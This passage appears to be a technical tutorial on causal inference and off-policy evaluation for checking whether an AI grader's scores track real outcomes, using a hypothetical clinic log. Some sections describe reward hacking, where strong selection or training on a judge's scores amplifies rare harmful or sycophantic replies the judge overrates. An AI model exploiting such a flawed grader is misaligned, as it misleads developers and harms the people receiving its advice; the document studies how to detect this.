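| Outcome, with its date | The analyst may mix early results with late ones |
| Reason for each missing outcome | The people who answer may not represent the rest |

Storing the probability is useful even if the developer still has the model, because recomputing it later can be inaccurate. Landesberg and Narayan recomputed probabilities by feeding finished answers back through the models. One of the systems they compared was a copy of the system that had written the answers, so the two sets of probabilities should have matched and every record should have counted equally. Instead, after weighting by the ratio of the two, every 100 records were only as informative as 26 equally weighted ones.

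Missing outcomes can reverse a result even when the advice was assigned at random. In a hypothetical clinic, 75% of children recover after high-graded advice and 70% after low-graded advice. After low-graded advice, the clinic reaches 90% of the families whose child recovered and 60% of the others, so the recorded recovery rate is 78%. High-graded advice includes asking parents to phone if the child isn't better, and the clinic hears from 90% of families whether or not the child recovered, so the recorded rate is 75%. High-graded advice therefore looks 3 points worse in the log, although it is actually 5 points better. Recording why each outcome is missing, such as a wrong number or a child in hospital, helps the analyst detect this. Frauen and colleagues describe a similar problem in human ratings, since raters may skip the longest and hardest examples.

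### Adjusting for recorded causes

When the log records a confounder, the analyst can compare high-graded and low-graded advice among cases with the same value of that confounder. In the example, the analyst calculates each grade's recovery rate separately for mild and severe cases, then averages the two rates, weighting them by how common each kind of case is. Half the cases are severe, so the adjusted recovery rates are (95 + 55)/2 = 75% with high-graded advice and (90 + 50)/2 = 70% with low-graded advice. The analyst should adjust only for things the advice could not have changed. A blood oxygen reading from the next day may already reflect the advice, and adjusting for it could remove part of the advice's effect from the estimate.

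Often nobody recorded severity directly, but the clinical notes contain traces of it. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) reviews ways to use text in place of a missing confounder. *Reading Between the Lines* argues that hidden ability leaves a "digital footprint" in people's profile descriptions, and that adjusting for the text therefore blocks the confounding. *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data* (Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith, 2024) proves that adjusting for a single imperfect guess at the missing confounder generally leaves some bias.

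The remaining bias can be large. If a classifier reads the notes in the example and judges severity correctly in 80% of cases, adjusting for its labels only narrows the difference from −19 to about −13 points. Even at 95% accuracy, high-graded advice looks 1.4 points worse. The few mislabelled cases matter because severity strongly affects both the advice and recovery.

Chen and colleagues propose using two guesses of the hidden condition instead. Two different language models each make a guess from a separate text written before treatment, such as nursing notes or a heart scan report. If the guesses are linked only through the condition and the recorded causes, the analyst can use their agreement to estimate how noisy they are and correct for it. In tests based on real hospital notes, the estimates had little bias when the guesses passed a preliminary check on how strongly they were associated,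 and were often biased when the guesses failed it. The basic method assumes that nobody acts on the texts, but an assistant acts on its prompt, so at least one text would have to be something the assistant never read.

Text is more useful when a model sampled the advice, because the prompt then contains everything that influenced the choice. In practice, though, few prompts occur twice, so the analyst needs a summary of each prompt that keeps everything relevant.

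### Negative controls

After adjusting for confounders, an analyst can repeat the comparison with an outcome that the advice could not have affected, called a negative control outcome. Any remaining difference in it points to bias. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, say that the treatment must not affect the control and that the control must share the confounders of the real outcome.

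*A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes a study of flu vaccination in older people. After adjustment, vaccinated people had an 18% lower risk of going to hospital with flu, but also a 17% lower risk of going to hospital with an injury, which no flu vaccine prevents. The researchers concluded that they had not fully controlled for confounding, probably because people who seek out vaccines also look after themselves in other ways.

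For advice, a convenient control is something that happened before the system gave the advice. Suppose 30% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones had been in hospital during the previous month. In the raw log, 26% of those who got high-graded advice had been in hospital, compared with 14% of those who got low-graded advice. The advice cannot have caused this 12-point gap. If the gap disappears when the analyst compares cases of equal severity, the adjustment has passed the test. If it doesn't, the analyst should look for a missing confounder before believing the result for recovery.

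Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which bias to look for, its expected direction, and what will count as no difference. The analyst then repeats the main analysis, changing only the outcome, which is replaced by the control. They cite a review of 184 papers in which 43.5% did not specify the type of bias and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it.

Logs from language models can supply a second control, a negative control exposure, which is a treatment that cannot affect the real outcome. A reply that the model sampled but nobody saw is one example, because it cannot have helped the patient. If its score still predicts recovery after adjustment, the score is picking up differences between cases and not the effect of advice. The unseen replies must not have been rejected based on the grader's scores, because best-of-N selection shows the highest-scoring reply, so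 no rejected reply can score higher than the one shown. Fresh samples from the same model and prompt meet this requirement.

A clean result does not rule out confounding. The control may be too rare to show a difference, two biases may cancel, or the control may miss one of the confounders. Measurement error or missing data can also produce a difference without any hidden confounder, as *Negative controls* warns.

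### Instruments

Sometimes chance affects who follows advice even though people make the final decision. The chance factor may then serve as an instrument. Shi and colleagues list three core conditions for an instrument: it must be associated with the treatment, affect the outcome only through the treatment, and be independent of the hidden confounders.

Randomly assigned access comes close to meeting them. Suppose a health service draws lots to decide which clinicians can use an assistant. With access, clinicians follow its advice in 60% of cases, and 73% of their patients recover. Without access, nobody can follow the advice, and 70% recover. The 3-point difference is the effect of offering access. If access matters only when clinicians follow the advice, the difference comes entirely from those 60% of cases, so following the advice raises recovery in them by 3/0.6, or 5 points. This calculation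 does not compare clinicians who follow the advice with clinicians who ignore it.

The lottery makes access independent of hidden confounders, but access could still affect patients in ways other than through the advice. For example, typing notes for the assistant might make clinicians more careful, which would help patients even when the advice was wrong.

Comparing people who have access to the assistant with people who don't measures the effect of advice against no advice, so on its own it doesn't test the grader. A developer can instead randomly assign users to two versions of the assistant whose replies differ in average score, which gives a sound comparison of the versions. But dividing the difference in recovery by the difference in scores doesn't give a reliable estimate of the effect of a higher score, because the versions may also differ in length, tone and speed.

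When there is no lottery to use as an instrument, researchers sometimes use habits, such as a doctor's preference for one drug. Shi and colleagues caution that such preferences are not random and may be related to the patients a doctor sees. A preference that is not a valid instrument for this reason can still serve as a negative control exposure if it has no effect of its own on the outcome.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

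No check can rule out every hidden cause, so the last step is to ask how strong one would have to be to explain the result. The formula for the error from severity gives a first answer. Imagine that some parents watch their child closely, and that this raises the chance of recovery from 60% to 80%. Attentive parents make up 60% of those whose clinician received high-graded advice and 35% of the rest. If the advice does nothing, the recovery rates are

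$$0.60 \times 80 + 0.40 \times 60 = 72\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.35 \times 80 + 0.65 \times 60 = 67\%$$

If a hidden cause is 25 percentage points more common among the high-graded cases and raises the recovery rate by 20 points, it produces a 5-point difference by itself, as large as the benefit in the example. Severity produced an error of 24 points, so a hidden cause with about a fifth of that influence would be enough to produce this difference.

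Cornfield and colleagues made this kind of argument about smoking in 1959. Zhao and colleagues call it the first formal sensitivity analysis of an observational study. If smoking did not cause lung cancer, some other cause would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the link. Few people thought a genetic predisposition could differ that much between the two groups, so the case that smoking causes lung cancer became stronger. A much weaker confounder could explain a 5-point benefit from advice.

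The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhao and colleagues take from a 2006 paper by Tan, puts a limit on the hidden cause without naming it. Let e(x) be the probability of high-graded advice given the recorded context x, and e(x,u) the probability given the hidden cause u as well. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The model requires that

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))} \le \Lambda$$

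Λ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding. With Λ = 2, knowing the hidden cause could at most double or halve the odds of high-graded advice. A severe case in the example has an 80% chance of high-graded advice, or odds of 4. The hidden cause could move those odds to anywhere from 2 to 8, or a probability of 67% to 89%.

A limit on the odds gives a range for the effect. For example, nobody knows how many of the 200 severe cases that got low-graded advice would have recovered with high-graded advice. If there is no hidden cause, the recovery rate would be 55%, as it was among the 800 severe cases that did get high-graded advice. With Λ = 2, recovery and non-recovery could each be half to twice as common as among those 800, so the recovery rate would be between 27.5% and 77.5%. Repeating this for the other three groups and averaging puts the effect of high-graded advice between −10 and +19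 points. With Λ = 1.2, the effect is between 0.2 and 9.6 points, and at slightly higher values of Λ the range includes zero.

These ranges are pessimistic because the model limits how strongly the hidden cause affects the advice but not how strongly it affects recovery. Parents' attention changes recovery by only 20 points, so a Λ of about 1.7 would be needed for it to produce the 5-point difference. The ranges also leave out sampling error, which Zhao and colleagues account for by repeating the calculation on resampled data.

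Kallus and Zhou use the same model to choose policies. They look for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over current practice under any hidden confounding the limit allows, and they keep current practice unless the data support a change. In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) derive the narrowest range that the assumptions allow for a policy's average outcome, and a more precise way to estimate it. A developer can use this method to check whether a new assistant's worst case still beats the old assistant.

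The result depends on Λ, and *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) calls the choice of its value an important unresolved issue. Recorded confounders give a rough guide to how large Λ might be. In the example, half of all cases got high-graded advice (odds of 1), but the odds among severe cases were 4. An analyst who had failed to record severity would have needed Λ = 4, so a conclusion that fails at Λ = 1.2 is fragile if people wrote the advice. If a model sampled the advice and the log holds the full prompt, Λ is 1 by design for the effect of offering the advice. The analyst then needs a sensitivity analysis only for uptake and for missing outcomes. Zhao and colleagues apply the same sensitivity model to missing outcomes.

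## Estimating the effect of better-graded advice

Averaging the recovery rates of mild and severe cases gave 75% for high-graded advice and 70% for low-graded advice. This calculation was easy because the log had a single confounder with two values. In practice, the context is a whole prompt and a target policy may give many kinds of advice, so analysts use general formulas. The same 2,000 cases illustrate how four common formulas work and how each one fails.

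All four assume that the log records every confounder and that the logging policy and the target policy overlap. They also assume that the advice in the log is the advice the person received, and that advice in one case does not change the outcome of another. The last assumption fails if a clinician learns something from Monday's reply and uses it on Tuesday's patients.

### Predicting the outcomes

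The direct estimator starts with an outcome model, m̂(x,a), which predicts the outcome of advice a in context x. The analyst fits the model to the log, predicts what would happen in each of the n logged cases if the target policy π gave the advice, and averages the predictions:

$$\hat V_{\text{direct}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid X_i)\,\hat m(X_i,a)$$

Suppose the policy π always gives high-graded advice. A model fitted separately to mild and severe cases predicts recovery in 95% of the 1,000 mild cases and 55% of the 1,000 severe ones, or 75% overall. For a policy that always gives low-graded advice, the model predicts 90% and 50%, or 70% overall.

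The estimate depends on the model's accuracy. A model that ignores severity predicts 63% for high-graded advice in every case, which is the confounded figure from the raw log, and more data won't correct it. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) points out that the analyst fits the model without regard to the target policy, so the model may predict poorly for the advice that policy usually gives, even if it is accurate for advice the policy rarely gives.

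### Weighting the records

Inverse propensity weighting needs no outcome model. It averages the recorded outcomes, but each record counts in proportion to its importance weight w, the target policy's probability of the advice divided by the logging policy's:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i Y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(A_i \mid X_i)}{\pi_0(A_i \mid X_i)}$$

If the target policy always gives high-graded advice, a mild case that received it has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, because the 200 such cases have to stand in for all 1,000 mild ones. A severe case has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and cases with low-graded advice have a weight of 0. The estimates for always high-graded and always low-graded advice are

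$$\frac{190 \times 5 + 440 \times 1.25}{2{,}000} = 75\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{720 \times 1.25 + 100 \times 5}{2{,}000} = 70\%$$

The estimate will be wrong if the propensities are wrong. For example, an analyst who assumes a propensity of 0.5 for every case gives all the high-graded records a weight of 2, and the estimate goes back to 63%.

Even with the right propensities, chance can change the estimate substantially. Suppose the assistant had happened to give high-graded advice to 220 mild cases instead of 200, and 95% of them recovered as before. The formula would then put the share who recovered at 79.75% and the share who did not at 25.25%, which add to 105%.

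The self-normalised estimator avoids this absurdity by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In the original log the weights add up to exactly 2,000 for either policy, so the estimates are still 75% and 70%. With the 20 extra mild cases they add up to 2,100, and the estimate for high-graded advice is 1,595/2,100, or 76.0%. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) proposed this estimator for training systems on their own logs. It has a slight bias that disappears as the log grows, and it doesn't correct for wrong propensities.

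Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that self-normalisation can be improved on when the log is large. The better method subtracts a fixed baseline β from every outcome before weighting and adds it back afterwards. Self-normalisation behaves like this method with β set to the target policy's own average outcome, which is usually not the best choice. In the example, the best β is about 0.93, because the records with the largest weights are mild cases and 95% of those recover. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalisation a convenient default when the log is very small.

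### Combining a model with weights

The doubly robust estimator begins with the outcome model's predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid X_i)\,\hat m(X_i,a) + w_i\big(Y_i - \hat m(X_i,A_i)\big)\right]$$

Take an outcome model that wrongly predicts 80% recovery for all high-graded advice. It expects 160 recoveries among the 200 mild cases, where there were 190, and 640 among the 800 severe cases, where there were 440. The correction uses these two errors:

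$$0.80 + \frac{(190-160)\times 5 + (440-640)\times 1.25}{2{,}000} = 0.80 - 0.05 = 75\%$$

The estimate is again 75% if the outcome model is right but the propensity is wrongly set to 0.5. The model predicts 190 and 440 recoveries, which equal the recorded numbers, so the correction is zero whatever the weights are. When both inputs are right, the formula gives 75% for high-graded advice and 70% for low-graded advice.

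| Estimate for always high-graded advice | Both inputs right | Outcome model wrong (80%) | Propensity wrong (0.5) | Both wrong | Standard error, both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75% | 80% | 75% | 80% | 1.3 points |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 75% | 75% | 63% | 63% | 3.3 points |
| Self-normalised | 75% | 75% | 63% | 63% | 1.4 points |
| Doubly robust | 75% | 75% | 75% | 63% | 1.3 points |

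The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate from 2,000 cases.

When the outcome model and the assumed propensities are both wrong, the doubly robust estimate is 12 points off, while the direct estimate with the same outcome model is only 5 points off. Dudík and colleagues show that the doubly robust estimate's bias is the average of Δ × δ over the cases, where Δ is the outcome model's error and δ is 1 minus the ratio of the true propensity to the assumed one. Here the product is −0.15 × 0.6 = −0.09 for mild cases and 0.25 × (−0.6) = −0.15 for severe ones, and the average is −0.12.

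The doubly robust estimate is more accurate when the model and the propensities are both slightly wrong, because its error depends on the product of their errors. If the true value is 75%, the model is 5 points too low in both groups, and the analyst uses propensities of 0.25 and 0.75 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, the direct estimate is 70%, inverse propensity weighting gives 67.3%, and the doubly robust estimate is 74.7%.

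Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine public classification data sets. They knew the correct label for every item, but had a program pick a label at random and kept only the record of whether it was right. The direct estimator's estimates of the error rate were biased by between 0.06 and 0.28, while weighting and the doubly robust estimator had almost no bias. They did not test self-normalisation. On a set of 20,000 items with 26 labels, the typical error was 0.213 for the direct estimator, 0.049 for weighting and 0.030 for the doubly robust estimator. On the two smallest sets, with 214 and 336 items, the direct estimator was more accurate than plain weighting despite its bias. The experiment's design favoured weighting, since every label had the same known probability of being picked.

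Weighting works much less well on free text. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark of chatbot answers, self-normalised weighting ranked pairs of systems correctly 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. A direct method ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly, and a doubly robust one 94.1%. The direct method had each system write new answers and predicted GPT-5's ratings from a cheaper judge's scores, so it did not depend on how often the old system wrote similar text.

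### Setting the estimates against the scores

To test the ranking claim, the analyst estimates the average outcome of several policies and checks whether they rank in the same order by outcome as by average score. In the example, if the grader gives 8 to the high-graded advice and 6 to the rest, the policy of always giving high-graded advice has an average score of 8, the logged mixture 7, and the policy of always giving low-graded advice 6. Their estimated recovery rates are 75%, 72.5% and 70%, so the two orders agree. This counts as only one comparison, because all three policies use the same two kinds of advice. With three unrelated policies, a grader whose scores had no relation to outcomes would still get the order right one time in six.

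The outcome model in this test must not rely on the grader's score. If it does, higher-scoring policies will have better predicted outcomes more or less by construction. Landesberg and Narayan could predict outcomes from scores because they were trying to rank systems, not test the grader. When the outcome estimates are independent of the score, the order by outcome can differ from the order by score, as it did in an audit of business advice in *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues, 2026).

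If the analyst then picks the policy with the best estimate, that estimate is also probably too high by chance. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) gives a lower bound on each policy's value to use in making this choice, so that a policy whose estimate rests on a few heavily weighted records doesn't win by luck.

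The effect claim needs an estimate for each case. Let A be 1 for one kind of advice and 0 for the other, e the propensity of the first kind, and m̂₁ and m̂₀ the predicted outcomes. The doubly robust effect estimate for case i is

$$\phi_i = \hat m_1 - \hat m_0 + \frac{A_i}{e}\,(Y_i - \hat m_1) - \frac{1-A_i}{1-e}\,(Y_i - \hat m_0)$$

A single φ is almost meaningless. In the example, a severe case that recovered has a φ of 0.61 if the advice was graded high and −2.45 if it was graded low. The second value can't be an effect on a probability, which must be between −1 and 1. The average φ over the 1,000 severe cases is 0.05, which is the true effect.

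The analyst then has the grader score one reply of each kind for every case, which requires no new outcome data, and fits a straight line relating φ to the difference in scores. An upward slope means that the choice of advice affects outcomes more in cases where the scores differ more. If the scores differ by 1 point in mild cases and 3 points in severe ones, but the effect on recovery is 5 points in both, the line is flat. The scores then show which kind of advice is better but not where the choice matters most.

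The selection claim is easiest to test if the service draws four candidate replies and sends one at random. In about a quarter of cases, it will send the reply the grader scores highest. The average outcome in those cases estimates what would happen if the service always sent the top-scoring reply, and the average over all cases estimates what happens now.

Most services generate one reply to a prompt and send it. The analyst can sample more replies to the same prompt and estimate u, the share that score lower than the logged reply. For best-of-N selection, the importance weight is N × uᴺ⁻¹, with ties broken at random. With N = 4, a reply in the middle of the range gets a weight of 0.5 and the best possible reply gets a weight of 4. No weight can exceed N, so the estimate stays fairly stable when N is small. The analyst also doesn't need to compute the probability of any text.

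### The within-prompt test

A clinic's log has only one outcome per prompt, so it cannot give Landesberg's within-prompt correlation directly. It can still be used to estimate an average over many prompts, which is probably the most useful test of a grader when a model sampled the advice.

The derivation starts from a new policy that favours higher scores slightly. It multiplies the logging policy's probability of each reply by exp(λS), where λ sets the strength of the preference, and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

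$$\pi_\lambda(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)\,e^{\lambda S(x,a)}}{Z_\lambda(x)}$$

This is an exponential tilt. At λ = 0 it leaves the logging policy unchanged. If m(x,a) is the true expected outcome of advice a in context x, the average outcome under the tilted policy is

$$V(\lambda) = E_X\Big[\sum_a \pi_\lambda(a \mid X)\, m(X,a)\Big]$$

When λ rises a little, the probability of a reply grows in proportion to how far its score is above the prompt's average score. Write that average, under the logging policy, as S̄(x). The slope of V at λ = 0 is then

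$$V'(0) = E_X\Big[\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid X)\,\big(S(X,a) - \bar S(X)\big)\, m(X,a)\Big] = E_X\big[\text{Cov}(S,Y \mid X)\big]$$

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their own averages, and it is positive when they tend to rise together. The slope is therefore the covariance of score and outcome within each prompt, averaged over prompts. If the slope is positive, shifting the model slightly towards higher-scoring replies improves outcomes.

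Estimating it takes one outcome per prompt:

$$\hat V'(0) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(S_i - \bar S(X_i)\big)\,Y_i$$

As before, the analyst finds S̄ by grading fresh replies to the same prompt, which need no outcomes. The analyst should leave the logged reply out of the average, because including it with four fresh replies would shrink the covariance by a fifth. The method fails if the developer has retired the model and cannot rerun it, or if people wrote the advice, because their replies can't be resampled.

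Overlap is not a problem here, because a reply the old model could not have written still has zero probability after tilting. Schindl, Shen and Kennedy (2024) make the same point in *Incremental effects for continuous exposures*, where they study this tilt for treatments such as doses.

The tilt is also closely related to how developers train models on a score. They usually maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

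$$\max_\pi \; E_\pi[S] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proves that the tilted policy is the only solution. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) credits this result to a 2022 paper by Korbak and colleagues. A positive slope therefore predicts that very light training on the score would help, if the training comes close to its mathematical optimum.

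### One prompt, three replies

Suppose a model gives one of three replies to a certain prompt. They score 4, 6 and 8, have probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and lead to success with probabilities of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65. The average score is 6 and the average success rate is 0.6625. The covariance is

$$0.25 \times (-2) \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 2 \times 0.65 = +0.025$$

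The grader passes the test on this prompt, even though its favourite reply is not the best one.

| Policy | Share of replies scoring 4, 6 and 8 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy (λ = 0) | 25%, 50%, 25% | 66.25% |
| Tilt with λ = 0.35 | 11%, 44%, 45% | 66.7% |
| Tilt with λ = 0.5 | 7%, 39%, 53% | 66.6% |
| Tilt with λ = 1 | 1%, 21%, 78% | 66.0% |
| Best of 2 | 6%, 50%, 44% | 67.2% |
| Best of 4 | 0%, 31%, 68% | 66.5% |
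| Always the top score | 0%, 0%, 100% | 65% |

Success rises at first, because the tilt mostly removes the worst reply. It peaks near λ = 0.35, and beyond about λ = 0.8 it is lower than with no tilt. Best-of-N selection shows the same pattern as N grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, as selection by score gets stronger, the true result either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once.

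Extrapolating from the slope alone would give a success rate of 67.5% at λ = 0.5, but the true rate is 66.6%. In *SLOPE and Designing Robust Studies for Generalization*, Miao, Zhao and Kang (2025) use the slope of a similar tilt to judge how robust a study is, and they warn that the slope is accurate only for small changes.

An analyst can estimate the effect of a larger tilt from the same log. The importance weight is exp(λS) divided by the average of exp(λS) over fresh replies to the prompt, so this again requires only scores. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) gives the gain at any λ as the covariance of the true outcome with these weights. The estimate becomes less precise as λ grows. For a treatment measured on a scale from 0 to 1, Schindl and colleagues show that n records give about as much precision for a large tilt of size δ as n/δ records would for a mild one, so n/δ is a kind of effective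 sample size.

Even the mild test would need about 12,500 records to estimate a covariance of 0.025 with a standard error of 0.01, if every prompt were like this one. Subtracting each prompt's predicted success rate from Y before multiplying reduces this to about 4,700. The subtraction adds no bias, even if the predictions are poor, as long as they use only the context and come from a model fitted on other records.

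A covariance also depends on the grader's scale. Dividing it by the average variance of the scores within a prompt (2 in the example) gives 0.0125, so the success rate rises by 1.25 percentage points for each point that a slight tilt adds to the average score. *Marginal Interventional Effects* (2022) defines effects of the same form, as the gain per person from an infinitesimal change in who receives a treatment. The figure is worth calculating separately for mild and severe cases, because a benefit in one group and a harm in the other can average out to zero.

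The test's most serious weakness is that it can miss rare bad replies. Suppose 1% of a model's replies are harmful and score one point higher than the rest. They hardly affect the covariance, but after a tilt with λ = 5 they make up 60% of the replies. Dandapanthula and colleagues study this situation, in which a judge agrees with experts on typical outputs but overrates a few unusual ones. In their experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with expert labels on the original model's outputs did not stop training from exploiting it. Labels on a sample that deliberately included more of the rare outputs reduced the problem. A positive slope in the log is therefore good evidence that light selection, such as best-of-2, will improve outcomes, but weak evidence that heavy training will.

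### Conversations with several replies

In a conversation, the first reply affects what the person writes next, and so the context of the second reply. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes its own setting, where each case is separate, from medical treatment plans, where a treatment similarly changes the patient's later condition.

With weighting, the analyst divides each reply's probability under the target policy by its probability under the logging policy, then multiplies these ratios together. Five replies that are each twice as likely under the target policy give a weight of 32, so estimates for long conversations soon depend on a handful of records. If the log has results along the way, such as a pupil's answer after each hint, the analyst can use per-step weights, which multiply only the ratios for the replies that came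 before each result.

A fitted value function replaces the outcome model. The analyst first fits a model that predicts the final outcome from the whole conversation. The analyst then averages that model's predictions over the last replies the target policy might give, fits a second model that predicts those averages from the conversation before the last reply, and repeats these steps back to the first message. This avoids huge weights, but an error in the model for a late turn carries over into the models for all earlier turns.

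The within-prompt test extends more easily to conversations with several replies. The prompt for each reply is the conversation so far, and the analyst subtracts the average score of fresh replies to that prompt from the reply's own score. The analyst then adds up these differences over the conversation, multiplies the sum by the final outcome, and averages across conversations to get the slope for tilting every reply at once toward higher scores. Doing this for each reply separately shows whether a better-scoring first reply matters more than a better-scoring fifth one.

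### Honest intervals

The standard errors so far leave out two common sources of false confidence. One is that a flexible outcome model fits the quirks of the records it was trained on, so its errors on those records understate its errors on new ones, and the doubly robust correction is too small. Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst splits the log into, for example, five parts, fits the models on four, applies them to the fifth, and repeats until each part has been held out once. The bias formula of Dudík, Langford and Li assumes this kind of separation between the data used to train the models and the data used to produce the estimate.

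The other is that records are not independent. Patients of the same clinician share that clinician's skill, and one patient may appear several times. In the example, the doubly robust estimate of the effect is 5 points with a standard error of 2.2, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 9.3 points. Suppose the 2,000 cases came from 40 clinicians with 50 cases each, and the contributions of two cases from the same clinician have a correlation of 0.05. The variance is then larger by a factor of

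$$1 + (50 - 1) \times 0.05 = 3.45$$

With this correlation, which most people would call negligible, the standard error rises to 4.1 points and the interval runs from −3 to 13, so the benefit is no longer clear.

A simple remedy is to resample whole clinicians instead of single records. The analyst draws 40 clinicians at random from the 40, allowing repeats, recomputes the estimate from all their cases, and does this many times to see how much the estimate varies. If patients move between clinicians, the calculation has to account for grouping by patient as well as by clinician. The analyst should also keep all of a patient's or clinician's records in the same part of the log during cross-fitting. Otherwise, the outcome model can learn a clinician's habits from one part and appear to predict them in another.

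## Overlap between the logged advice and the advice being judged

All four estimators need overlap. The cough example had plenty, since each kind of advice had at least a 20% chance of being given in every case, but real logs often have far less. A failure of overlap is structural if the logging policy could never have given the advice in question, and practical if it could have but rarely did. A longer log helps only with a practical failure.

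### Advice the logging policy could never give

Fixed rules are one cause of structural failure. If an assistant always advises clinicians to refer infants under three months to hospital, its log has no cases where a clinician received different advice for an infant that young.

Another cause is how language models sample text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers often stop it from choosing improbable ones. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines the common methods. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose the next word is "rest" with probability 60%, "fluids" with 32% and "oximetry" with 5%. With p = 0.9, the model keeps only "rest" and "fluids", so it never recommends oximetry at that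 point. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so in principle each prompt has only one possible reply.

Truncation also changes the propensities. Removing "oximetry" raises the probability of "rest" to 60/92, or 65%, and the log should store this figure.

*Stale but Stable* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes two ways around the problem. One is to turn truncation off when the model samples, so that it can produce any token. Clinicians will then occasionally see an odd word. The other is to apply the old model's truncation to the new model as well, but the analyst then evaluates a restricted version of the new assistant instead of the one the clinic would use. Overlap is only needed in one direction, so it doesn't matter if the old assistant gave advice that the new one never would.

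The average importance weight offers a partial check, because it should be close to 1 when overlap holds. In the log of 1,000 mild and 1,000 severe cases, the old assistant never advised measuring blood oxygen. Suppose a new assistant gives that advice in every severe case and high-graded advice in every mild one. Only the 200 logged mild cases with high-graded advice have any weight, 5 each, so the average weight over all 2,000 cases is 0.5. Plain weighting gives a recovery rate of 47.5%, because it counts every severe case as a failure. The self-normalised estimate is 95%, which is the recovery rate for mild cases alone. Self-normalising always rescales the average weight to 1, so the analyst has to check the average first.

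A low average weight can also come from a practical failure. If the old assistant gives some advice once in 10,000 cases, a log of 2,000 cases has an 82% chance of containing no example of it. The weights look the same whether the assistant never gives the advice or gives it too rarely to appear in the log, so the analyst has to read the assistant's rules and sampling settings to tell which.

### Effective sample size

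The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative as the weighted ones. The usual formula, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) credits to Kong's work in the 1990s, is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the policy of always giving high-graded advice, the weights of 5 for 200 mild cases and 1.25 for 800 severe ones add up to 2,000 and their squares to 6,250, so

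$$\text{ESS} = \frac{2{,}000^2}{200 \times 5^2 + 800 \times 1.25^2} = \frac{4{,}000{,}000}{6{,}250} = 640$$

If the old assistant had chosen the advice by tossing a coin, all 1,000 high-graded records would have had a weight of 2, and the ESS would have been 1,000. The actual ESS is 360 lower because each mild case has to count four times as much as each severe one.

The formula uses only the weights, so it is a rough guide to precision. With 640 ordinary records, a recovery rate of 75% would have a standard error of 1.7 points. The self-normalised estimate has a smaller standard error, 1.4 points, because the most heavily weighted records are mild cases, nearly all of which recover.

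Medical studies of more complicated policies have reported much smaller figures. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated treatment policies learned from a stroke registry, one of which had an ESS of 93.6 among 44,894 patients. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a language model's treatment decisions had an ESS of 2.1 among 500 patients, and a single patient carried 63% of the total weight. The resulting average depends on about two patients, which is too few to support any conclusion about those decisions.

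Choosing by score also reduces the effective sample size, although the weights for best-of-N selection never exceed N. When scores have no ties, the average squared weight is N²/(2N − 1), so a log of 2,000 records has an effective sample size of 875 for best-of-4 but only about 16 for best-of-256. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) found a similar fall on a set of mathematics problems, from 3,973 prompts at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256.

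Analysts often cap the largest weights to raise the ESS, but *Stable Asynchrony* notes that this introduces bias. In the example, a cap of 2.5 raises the ESS from 640 to 900 but lowers the self-normalised estimate from the correct 75% to 68.3%, because mild cases now count for too little. The ESS measures how even the weights are, so an analyst can raise it by making the weights less accurate. In the sepsis study, a cap of 20 on the ratio at each step affected 89% of the language model's ratios.

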